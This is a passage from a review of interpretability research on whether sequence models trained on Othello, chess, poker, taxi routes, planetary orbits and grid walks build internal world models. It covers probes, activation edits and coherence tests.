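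| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |
| Player to move | White | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |

Suppose a linear probe could compute the colour from $m$ and $t$. It would need weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $k$ such that $am + bt + k$ is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two black rows, this requires

$$a + b + k > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + k > 0$$

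Adding these gives $2k > 0$. The two white rows require

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a + b + k < 0$$

Adding these gives $2k < 0$. The constant can't be both positive and negative, so no such probe exists. A linear probe failed on network Q in the porch example for the same reason. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two numbers, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

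The argument assumes that the activations contain $m$ and $t$ but not their product. If the network had also computed each disc's colour and stored it as a separate number, a linear probe would have found it. The probe's score of 75 per cent suggests that the network didn't, because a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 73 per cent, given that slightly under half of the squares are empty on average over a whole game.

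Ownership is also the more convenient description for predicting moves. A move is legal if it starts a line of "their" discs that ends in one of "mine". This rule is the same for both players, whereas a rule in terms of colours would need one version for Black and another for White. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) similarly notes that the network in effect alternates between playing Black and White as the sequence gets longer. It also reports that a linear probe worked on an Othello network with only one layer, so a network doesn't have to be deep for a probe to read the board from it.

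Because the network represents discs by ownership, a disc that nobody has flipped switches between "mine" and "theirs" when the turn passes to the other player, while a disc that has just been flipped keeps its label. This would seem strange to a person who follows the game by colour. Nanda and colleagues consider it an example of the danger of projecting human preconceptions onto a network, because a probe can only find what researchers have thought to look for. The first linear probes alone would have seemed to show that the network had no simple representation of the board.

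### Editing by vector addition

If the network represents the board linearly, editing that representation should be simple. To make the network treat a square as "mine", Nanda and colleagues only had to add the probe's weights for that label and square to the residual stream at every layer. In 1,000 tests that flipped a disc, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. It was about as effective as Li and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations to satisfy a nonlinear probe and averaged 0.12 errors. Nanda and colleagues could also erase a disc by pushing the activations towards "empty".

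The network could keep a second copy of the board that these edits miss. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for one after layer 5, where a linear probe was 99.4 per cent accurate. The test removed the part of the activations along the probe's directions, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe scored 33 per cent, no better than guessing among the three labels. This is good evidence that the layer holds no other linear copy, though a linear probe could have missed a nonlinear one.

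### How the network might compute the board

Because the network represents the board state linearly, Nanda and colleagues could trace some of that representation back to the parts of the network that produce it. Empty squares are the easiest to trace because a square is filled once its token has appeared in the sequence, apart from the four central squares, which are filled from the start. Attention in the first layer copies this information from earlier moves to the current position. A probe could separate empty from filled squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before that step and 98.9 per cent after it.

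Representing which player owns each disc takes more computation. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the units that determine which earlier moves the network draws on, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. They also found directions in the activations that represent which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the direction for one flipped disc, the network averaged 0.49 errors, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

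The network has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so it can't compute the board as a programmer would, by replaying the game and updating the discs after each move. The directions for flipped discs are a clue to how it computes the board instead, but Nanda and colleagues didn't work out the whole computation.

They also found that the board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. If the network always computed the board and then used it to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal, so a simpler rule could often give the right answer. But edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99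 without an edit. The network therefore seems to combine the board with something else late in the game.

### Shared parts of the 192 directions

The linear probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each of the 64 squares. They don't capture that "mine" on D4 and "mine" on D5 are the same kind of fact, or that the two squares are neighbours. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tests whether the directions can be built from shared parts.

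Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label (mine, theirs or empty). It also learns to turn the activations into a matrix $B$, which records which label goes with which square. In the ideal case, $B$ is a sum with one term per square, obtained by multiplying every number in the square's vector by every number in its label's vector:

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{c(s)}^\top$$

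To find the label of a square, the probe computes $r_s^\top B f_c$ for each label and picks the highest score. Take a board with two squares, whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the labels be (1, 1) for mine, (1, −1) for theirs and (−1, 0) for empty. If the first square is mine and the second is theirs,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first square's vector selects the top row, (1, 1). Multiplying this row by each label vector, number by number, and adding the results gives 2 for mine, 0 for theirs and −1 for empty, so the probe correctly labels the square "mine". To flip the disc, researchers would change only the top row, to (1, −1).

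This probe was 99 per cent accurate with 52 numbers per square vector and two per label vector, and it used about 58 per cent as many weights as the ordinary linear probes. Compressing the ordinary probes to the same size, without separating squares from labels, reduced their accuracy to 85 per cent. The separation therefore captures a real regularity in the directions. Edits made with the new probe also changed the predicted moves as expected, with almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once.

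The square vectors form a rough map of the board, although nobody gave the probe any information about which squares are adjacent. About 60 per cent of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 per cent for a control probe trained on the same boards but with random codes in place of the network's activations. Some of the map-like structure therefore comes from the games.

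The square vectors hold relations that stay fixed from game to game, as a cognitive map does, while the matrix holds the current position. The probe combines squares with labels in the way that the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine combines places with sights. But Whittington and colleagues built that operation into their network, whereas Lee and colleagues built it into the probe. Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Othello-GPT represents squares and labels separately or multiplies them. They have shown that the network's representation of the board can be described this way. Showing that the network uses the map of squares would take a different experiment.

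### Other architectures

Most of this evidence comes from one network, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Models pretrained on ordinary text had no clear advantage over models trained from scratch, and often did worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

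Yuan and Søgaard then tested whether the models had learned similar representations. They looked for a linear transformation from one model's activations to another's for the same games, and measured how similar the results were. In some tests they used matching pairs of activations to find the transformation, and in others they used none. Without pairs, the similarity scores ranged from 73 to 97 per cent, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

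The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The scores compare models with one another, not with the actual board, so the models could share a record of the moves or some other feature of the games. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games each. After training on that many random games, they still chose illegal moves 24 to 38 per cent of the time, so models can score highly on similarity without a good grasp of the board. The low error rates do show that many kinds of network can learn the rules from moves, but the probes and edits on Othello-GPT remain better evidence of how a network represents the position.

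### Chess pieces and players

Chess is a harder test because its pieces move in different ways. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, played by people rather than generated at random. This was about 120 times as many games as the Othello network trained on human games had seen. He suspected that edits had worked poorly on that network because it had seen too few games. The chess networks received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted the next character.

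The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had departed from every training game by the tenth turn, so it wasn't repeating games from memory.

Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as one of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. He trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, which avoids the problem of colour because each probe covers only positions with the same player to move. The best probe was 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) confirms that linear probes on chess networks succeed for "mine or yours" and fail for "white or black", as they do for Othello.

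Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the residual stream. He then checked whether the network's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. In 5,000 positions, 92 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal on that board after the edit, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit.

Much of this improvement could have come from suppressing moves by the deleted piece, which wouldn't require the network to treat its square as empty. There is some evidence that the network does treat the square as empty. After the edit, only 85.4 per cent of its moves were legal on the original board, partly because it now moved other pieces onto squares that were occupied on that board. For example, with the pawn on C2 deleted, it could move its queen there. But the edits were less precise than in Othello, and deleting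 one pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

Human games also have latent variables that aren't on the board. Strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates the players' skill. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish games played by people rated below 1550 Elo (the usual measure of chess strength) from games played by people rated above 2050. It was 90.5 per cent accurate on the larger network and 69.3 per cent on an untrained one.

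He then subtracted the network's average activations in games by weak players from its average activations in games by strong players, and added the difference to its activations while it played. In games from the normal starting position, its score against Stockfish rose from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. In games that began with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it in normal games reduced the score to 11.9 per cent.

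A likely explanation is that random moves look like the work of bad players, so a network trained to predict the next move predicts more bad moves. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4 per cent of the games with random openings as low-skill. So the network had been playing below its ability because it had inferred that the players were low-skill. It uses this latent state differently from its representation of the board, because the players' skill affects which moves are likely but not which are legal.

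Researchers have shown that networks trained on Othello or chess moves encode the state of the board in their activations, and that editing this encoding changes the predicted moves to match. These networks therefore meet both of Millière and Buckner's conditions for a representation, and they have a world model in the narrower sense. The wider sense also requires a mechanism that computes how a move would change the board. Nanda and colleagues found directions for flipped discs that may be part of such a mechanism, but they didn't test whether the network could predict a future board.

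### Games with hidden cards

In Othello and chess, the moves determine the board completely, so a perfect player could always be certain of it. In many other situations the sequence leaves the state uncertain, and the best that a network can do is represent how probable each possible state is. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. If $h$ is the sequence so far and $z$ is a possible hidden state, the probability of the next item $x$ is

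$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_z P(x \mid z, h)\, P(z \mid h)$$

The belief state is the last term, $P(z \mid h)$. Suppose a card player has a strong hand 20 per cent of the time, and raises the bet 90 per cent of the time with a strong hand and 30 per cent of the time with a weak one. After one raise, the probability of a strong hand is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.43$$

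If the player follows the same strategy in the next round, the probability of another raise is 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.3, or about 0.56. A network that predicts 0.56 must have used the earlier raise. But it could have learned how often one raise follows another without representing the hand.

With three hidden states, each belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Adam Shai and colleagues showed in 2024 that such an arrangement of points could be recovered from a transformer's residual stream. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and produce visible symbols as they go. Researchers can calculate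 the correct belief state after every symbol and compare it with the activations, just as they can compare an Othello network's activations with the actual board.

Kamel and colleagues looked for belief states in poker, where players can't see each other's cards. They trained a version of GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines private cards with shared ones. During training, the network had to fill in items that the researchers had removed from the record of a hand, rather than predict the next item.

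A nonlinear probe could identify the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98 per cent accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80 per cent. The simulated games contained too few straights, flushes and other rare hands to test the probes on them. The cards determine the type of hand, so this test involved no uncertainty. To study uncertainty, Kamel and colleagues hid every other player's private cards and trained a nonlinear probe to predict one player's chance of winning. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, and so accounted for about a third of the variation.

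This is much weaker evidence than the board-game results. A network could estimate the chance of winning, a single number, from the strength of the visible cards without representing how probable each opposing hand is. The information was also clearest in the earliest layers, where the network has done the least to combine the cards with the betting. Kamel and colleagues' main experiments include neither a comparison with an untrained network nor an edit to the activations, so they don't show whether the network uses what the probes found. A stronger test would edit the estimated probability of an opponent's hand and check whether the predicted bets change by the amount the formula implies.

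## Does accurate prediction show that a network holds one coherent model?

A network has a coherent model of its domain if it makes the same predictions after any two sequences that lead to the same state. For example, its predictions should be the same after two Othello openings that produce the same board with the same player to move. A network can predict well without meeting this condition, because ordinary games and routes rarely test it. Researchers have therefore examined how Othello-GPT computes its representation of the board, and have compared networks' predictions across sequences chosen to expose inconsistencies.

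### A board computed from local rules

In 2024, student researchers in a training programme created by Nanda tried to work out how Othello-GPT derives the state of the board from a list of moves. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, they found that it uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One unit, for example, represents this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, label B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

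Suppose Black plays A4 when there are white discs on B4 and C4 and a black one on D4. The two white discs are trapped and turn black. B4, C4 and D4 are now all Black's, and White moves next, so "theirs" is the correct label. But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours. If D4 is also white and E4 is empty, Black has trapped nothing in this row, and the move must have been legal because it trapped discs in another line. B4, C4 and D4 stay white, but the rule still labels them "theirs", so other rules have to outweigh it. The students conjectured that the network adds up many such rules, which sometimes contradict one another but almost always give the right total.

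Mitchell compares a collection of rules about particular Othello squares to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by piling circles on circles. She wants a world model to be causal, abstract and easy to use. She accepts that edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board have shown it to be causal, but rules about particular squares would not help on a 10-by-10 board.

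Li and colleagues' definition of a world model is less demanding, because it doesn't restrict how the earlier layers compute the board. By that definition, the local rules describe how the network implements its world model and aren't evidence that it lacks one. They are also a natural solution for a network that has too few layers to replay a long game but can apply many rules at once. The finding raises a doubt about reliability, since a network with no general rule for trapping discs might make mistakes in unusual positions. Tests of its predictions can show how often it does.

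### Why legal predictions are weak evidence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), show that a high rate of legal predictions can be poor evidence of a coherent world model. They imagine a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is legal until it is full.

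Two states can allow the same next moves but different later ones. If the domain has finitely many states and no two are duplicates, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that some sequence of moves is legal from one state but not the other. That sequence may be hard to find. For one pair of Connect-4 positions in the paper, the shortest such sequence had four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves were legal from both positions.

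### Two tests on a single street

A driver starts at corner 1 of a street with five corners, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. Each move is one block east (E) or west (W). The routes EEW and EWE both end at corner 2, while EEE ends at corner 4. Both directions are open at corners 2 and 4, so it takes two moves to tell them apart: EE is possible from corner 2 but not from corner 4.

| Continuation | From corner 2 | From corner 4 |
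|---|---|---|
| EE | possible | impossible |
| EW | possible | possible |
| WE | possible | possible |
| WW | impossible | possible |

Vafa and colleagues' compression test compares histories that reach the same state. The routes EEW and EWE end at the same corner, so a network should permit the same continuations after both. If it permits EE after only one of them, it is treating that corner as two different places. Their distinction test compares histories that reach different states. The network should permit EE but not WW after EEW, and WW but not EE after EEE. If it permits all four two-move continuations after both routes, it is failing to distinguish the corners where they end.

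A trained network gives at least a tiny probability to everything, so the researchers count a continuation as permitted if each of its moves has a probability above 0.01. Suppose histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B$ be the set of continuations that are possible from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, each cut off at the move that makes the difference, and let $D$ be the set that the network permits after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

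$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D|}{|B|}$$

If we look only two moves ahead from corners 2 and 4, $B$ contains just EE, so recall is 1 if the network separates the histories by EE and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that actually separate the two states. In the compression test, no continuation should separate the histories, so a pair scores 1 if the network treats them alike and 0 if it doesn't.

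### Taxi routes in Manhattan

To apply these tests to a real map, Vafa and colleagues took the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, a second from "noisy" shortest routes (calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic), and a third from random walks.

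For pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data, between 96 and 99 per cent of the three networks' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The table compares the usual measures with the new ones.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
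| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network could tell different states apart almost perfectly, but it failed the compression test in half of the cases, treating two routes to the same state differently. It passed every time when the test covered only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations.

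Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever a route allowed it. When a route included an impossible turn, their algorithm added a street chosen to make as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The map drawn from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes included streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random departures from a correct map.

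The drawing shouldn't be taken as a picture of something inside the network, because the algorithm has to produce a single map even if no single map fits the routes, and the algorithm itself determines which false street to add. The comparison with the control is better evidence than the map's odd appearance.

### Detours, and two Othello networks

A network that has learned the map should be able to recover from a wrong turn. To test this, the researchers had each network generate a route but sometimes replaced its turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. In games played by the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, they likewise replaced some moves with other legal ones. The table gives the percentage of routes or games that were still valid.

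| Network | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest routes | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Taxi, random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Othello, championship games | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Othello, random games | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

The Othello networks differed just as much on the coherence tests. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. The students had found their local rules in a network trained on random games, so a collection of local rules can evidently produce almost perfectly coherent predictions.

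Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks recover more structure from random data than from real-world data. This is plausible because random play visits unusual states that experts avoid, but the random datasets were also much larger. The random-game Othello network trained on about 180 times as many games as the championship network, and the random taxi walks contained about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest routes. Some evidence suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. The network for noisy taxi routes trained on about 14 times as many tokens as the network for shortest routes, but it did no better at compression or handling detours.

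They also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of cases, and the best model, a version of Qwen 1.5, reached 53 per cent. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The scores also count any reasoning error as incoherence, because the model had to work through the clues again for each judgement.

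### Does a failed test mean there is no model?

A probe's score shows whether the activations carry information about the state, averaged over ordinary histories. Coherence tests show whether the network's predictions depend on the state consistently, including after histories that rarely occur. A network can do well on a probe and badly on a coherence test. In the taxi study, a probe could read the current intersection from the shortest-route network 91 per cent of the time, but when random detours replaced a tenth of the network's turns, only 8 per cent of its routes were valid. The study includes no edits to the activations, so it doesn't show whether the network used the location that the probe found.

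The compression test is also very strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled up to 30 complete continuations of one history and scored the pair 0 if a single turn in any of them fell below the threshold after the other. The scores also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the random-walk network's compression score rises to 0.79, while its precision is 1.00 and its recall 0.97. At 0.000001, compression reaches 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11 because almost everything now passes the threshold. Vafa and colleagues call the network's world model incoherent at every threshold. That is true if coherence must be perfect, but the scores at 0.0001 look more like those of a good model with some faults.

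For the networks trained on shortest routes, low recall may have another cause. A network that predicted shortest routes perfectly would give almost no probability to a legal turn away from the destination, so it would rule out many legal continuations even if it had the whole map. The same applies to networks trained on the games of Othello champions, who avoid bad legal moves. But this can't explain the detour results, because after a detour the network only had to continue with some valid route.

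A network that fails a coherence test therefore does not base its predictions on the correct state alone. It may still represent the state approximately and combine it with other information about the history, which Li and colleagues' definition allows. The random-walk taxi network fits that description well. For the shortest-route and championship networks, there is better evidence of knowledge that works along familiar routes and openings than of a model they can use elsewhere.

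### Testing what carries over to new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested networks by fine-tuning them, which means training them further, on a few examples of a new task. A few examples never determine the whole task, so a network has to fill in the rest using its own assumptions. If it has a model of the domain, those assumptions should be based on the domain's states.

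In the Othello version, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled histories. They then checked its predictions on other histories, and repeated the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. Histories that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, and those that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The researchers scaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also tested a domain like the five-corner street above, with an extra move for staying put.

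| Domain | Transformer | Same state, same prediction | Different states, different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five positions | untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five positions | trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | trained on sequences | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On the street-like task, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) scored 0.78 and 0.92, much better than the transformer. In Othello, training on 20 million games didn't improve the transformer's score on either measure, although its most probable move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

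The second measure may wrongly penalize a network that represents the board well, because such a network would make similar predictions for boards that differ by one disc, whereas the random labels treat all boards as unrelated. The first measure doesn't have this problem. A network that relied only on the board would score 1 on it, so the trained transformer must also have used other features of the move history.

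In a further test, the new tasks depended on the board in a more natural way, and training on games helped a great deal. At judging whether Black or White had more discs, the transformer trained on games was 95.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. All five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested did better on all three such tasks after training on games. These results suggest that the networks carry over useful information about the board, mixed with other things, although Vafa and colleagues emphasise that the networks don't use the board as the basis for new tasks.

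Networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. It had recovered enough of the board to do the task it was originally trained for.

This conflicts less with the Othello-GPT probe results than it may seem to. If its errors were independent, a probe that labels 99.6 per cent of squares correctly would get all 64 right on only about 77 per cent of boards (0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77).

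### Planets without gravity

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper concerns the history of astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions, and Newton later explained them by a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R-squared above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

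$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Even with 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as training examples, its predictions were poor. The researchers next fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five different samples of systems they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance at all.

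A network could reasonably have ignored the planet's mass in this law. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its mass, so the mass cancels out, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about how heavy it is. The researchers allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training examples. Within one system only the distance changes, so the network only had to apply the inverse-square rule. In another version, the two bodies had comparable masses and visibly affected each other's motion, but the resulting formula was still wrong.

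For comparison, a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that already had the state. The transformer had the harder task of extracting the state from a list of coordinates.

The experiment gives good evidence that the network didn't organise what it had learned around Newton's variables. The network could still have had another model of orbits, such as Kepler's ellipses, which would be enough to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a model that the researchers specify in advance.

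### Two sets of rules in one network

If a network learns two games with conflicting rules, it could keep a separate model of each or share one between them. Chawla and colleagues tested this by training transformers on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line. Suppose there are white discs on B1, C1 and D1 and a black disc on E1, and Black plays A1. In ordinary Othello all three white discs turn black, but in NoMidFlip the one on C1 stays white. The network receives only the moves, so the same list of moves can produce two different boards, depending on which game's rules apply.

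The network mostly used one code for both games. The probe directions for the two sets of boards were nearly identical in the early and late layers, and edits made with one game's probe worked almost as well on the other game. Another variant kept the rules of ordinary Othello but gave each square a different token. Here the two games' probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 is identical, but this rose to 0.98 after a rotation to align them. Random directions aligned the same way reached 0.68. The shared code therefore reflects the structure of the game more than the tokens.

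When a list of moves is legal in both games, the best prediction is a weighted mixture of the predictions for each game. If the two games are equally probable, and 10 next moves are legal in ordinary Othello and 8 in NoMidFlip, a move legal only in ordinary Othello should get a probability of 0.5 × 1/10, or 0.05. A move legal in both should get 0.05 + 0.5 × 1/8, or about 0.11. The network therefore has to estimate how probable each game is.

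Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers, which respond mainly to squares where the two boards differ. They edited these components and measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal in only one of the games. Without an edit, 48 per cent went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Pushing the components one way raised this to 68 per cent, and the other way cut it to 1 per cent. Disabling them made moves legal only in the wrong game about 100 times more probable, but an overall accuracy score would barely show this, because the total probability of legal moves fell only from 99.9 to 96.4 per cent.

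A third variant, in which trapped discs disappear, gave a different result. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 in 20 million of its games to still be legal in ordinary Othello by the tenth move. On sequences legal in both games, a probe could read the ordinary board from the fifth layer with about 99 per cent accuracy, but the variant's board with only 67 per cent. Such sequences almost always come from ordinary Othello, and the network in effect treated them that way, representing the variant's board less accurately. The study tested only equal mixtures of two games in one size of transformer, so it is unclear how a network would handle many sets of rules, or rare ones.

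### When the rules are broken

Even the coherent Othello network makes some illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had it play 1,000 games against itself, choosing moves at random according to its own probabilities. Of these games, 11.5 per cent contained an illegal move, which works out at about 0.2 per cent per move. Li and colleagues reported a lower rate, 0.01 per cent, because they checked only the most probable move, while random sampling sometimes picks an improbable one. Cao and colleagues also used the network's probabilities to calculate the chance that a game would contain an illegal move by move 58. The result was 7.1 per cent, excluding positions where a player had to pass.

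Cao and colleagues then asked whether the activations reveal that a move has broken a rule. They divided violations into moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

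Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from each move to the next, and compares the four shifts before a move with the four that start at it. After an illegal move, the shifts tended to be smaller than usual. This detector scored 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. The overall score rose to about 0.75 when they first passed the activations through the best of eight types of sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes activations as a small number of active features. At the cut-off they chose, the basic detector also flagged 37 per cent of legal moves, too many for it to be reliable in practice.

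In these detection tests, the researchers inserted the illegal moves into otherwise legal games. The scores therefore show how the network's activations change when its input breaks a rule, but not whether anything in the activations distinguishes the network's own illegal moves before it makes them.

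## When do sequence models plan from a map rather than follow learned routes?

A model plans from a map if it works out a route to a goal from an internal representation of the layout, so that changing the representation changes the route. The results for the taxi networks suggest that training on random walks favours maps more than training on shortest routes does, though the training sets also differed greatly in size. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training in a smaller world and examined the networks' activations as well as their routes.

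### Exploring a grid and finding routes in it

Three copies of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers, were trained on 4-by-4 grids. Each of the 16 places had an arbitrary two-letter name, and the layout of names changed from one grid to the next. A network couldn't memorise where a name such as "aq" was, so it had to work out each layout from the current sequence.

- The foraging network trained on random walks of 120 steps, written as alternating names and compass directions. It had to predict each next item.
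- The shortest-path network received a walk that visited every place exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and had to produce a shortest path between them.
- The hybrid network began as a copy of the shortest-path network. It then trained further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of the complete tour.

In the foraging network's task, "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST" has to continue with "aa", because the four moves cancel out. On 5-by-5 grids, larger than any in its training data, 98.3 per cent of the network's next steps were valid. Its accuracy on ordinary grids depended on how much of the walk it had received. After two or three steps it was always right, and it strongly tended to reverse its last move, which is always possible. Accuracy fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps and was above 96 per cent beyond 30, by which point the network had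 almost stopped favouring reversals. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a local rule to a map.

The shortest-path network scored 100 per cent on its own task and zero when the walk had any other length. On 5-by-5 grids, it found only 3.6 per cent of routes from one edge to the opposite edge, which need four moves in the same direction and so can't occur in a 4-by-4 grid. The hybrid found 78 per cent of these routes but averaged 42 per cent over all routes on 5-by-5 grids.

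Linear probes recovered a place's coordinates from the foraging network with an R-squared of 0.15 after the first layer and 0.93 after the eighth. In the last two layers, the activations grouped places by the moves available there, so all four central places were in the same group. This grouping is useful for predicting the next move. In the shortest-path network, places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid had nearly identical activations. The evidence on the two route-finding networks is weaker because it comes from plots of the main directions of variation rather than coordinate probes.

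To test whether the networks still relied on the directions, the researchers chose a layer and set the activations at all earlier direction words to zero. If a network has already combined those directions into a position, this should not reduce its accuracy. On loops of 4 to 12 moves, the foraging network's accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers and 100 per cent from layer 8 onwards, the same layer at which the coordinates were easiest to read. The accuracy of the two route-finding networks rose only gradually with later layers, and they depended on the directions through all 12 layers.

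This comparison is somewhat unfair because the foraging network only had to close a loop, while the others had to produce a whole path. Still, the sharp change at layer 8 is good evidence that the foraging network builds a representation of position and then relies on it.

### Why exploration might favour a map

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that a random walk is too unpredictable for simple rules, since it can return to any place by any path, so a network has to represent the layout to reduce its errors. A complete tour of 16 places is much more regular, and a network can exploit this.

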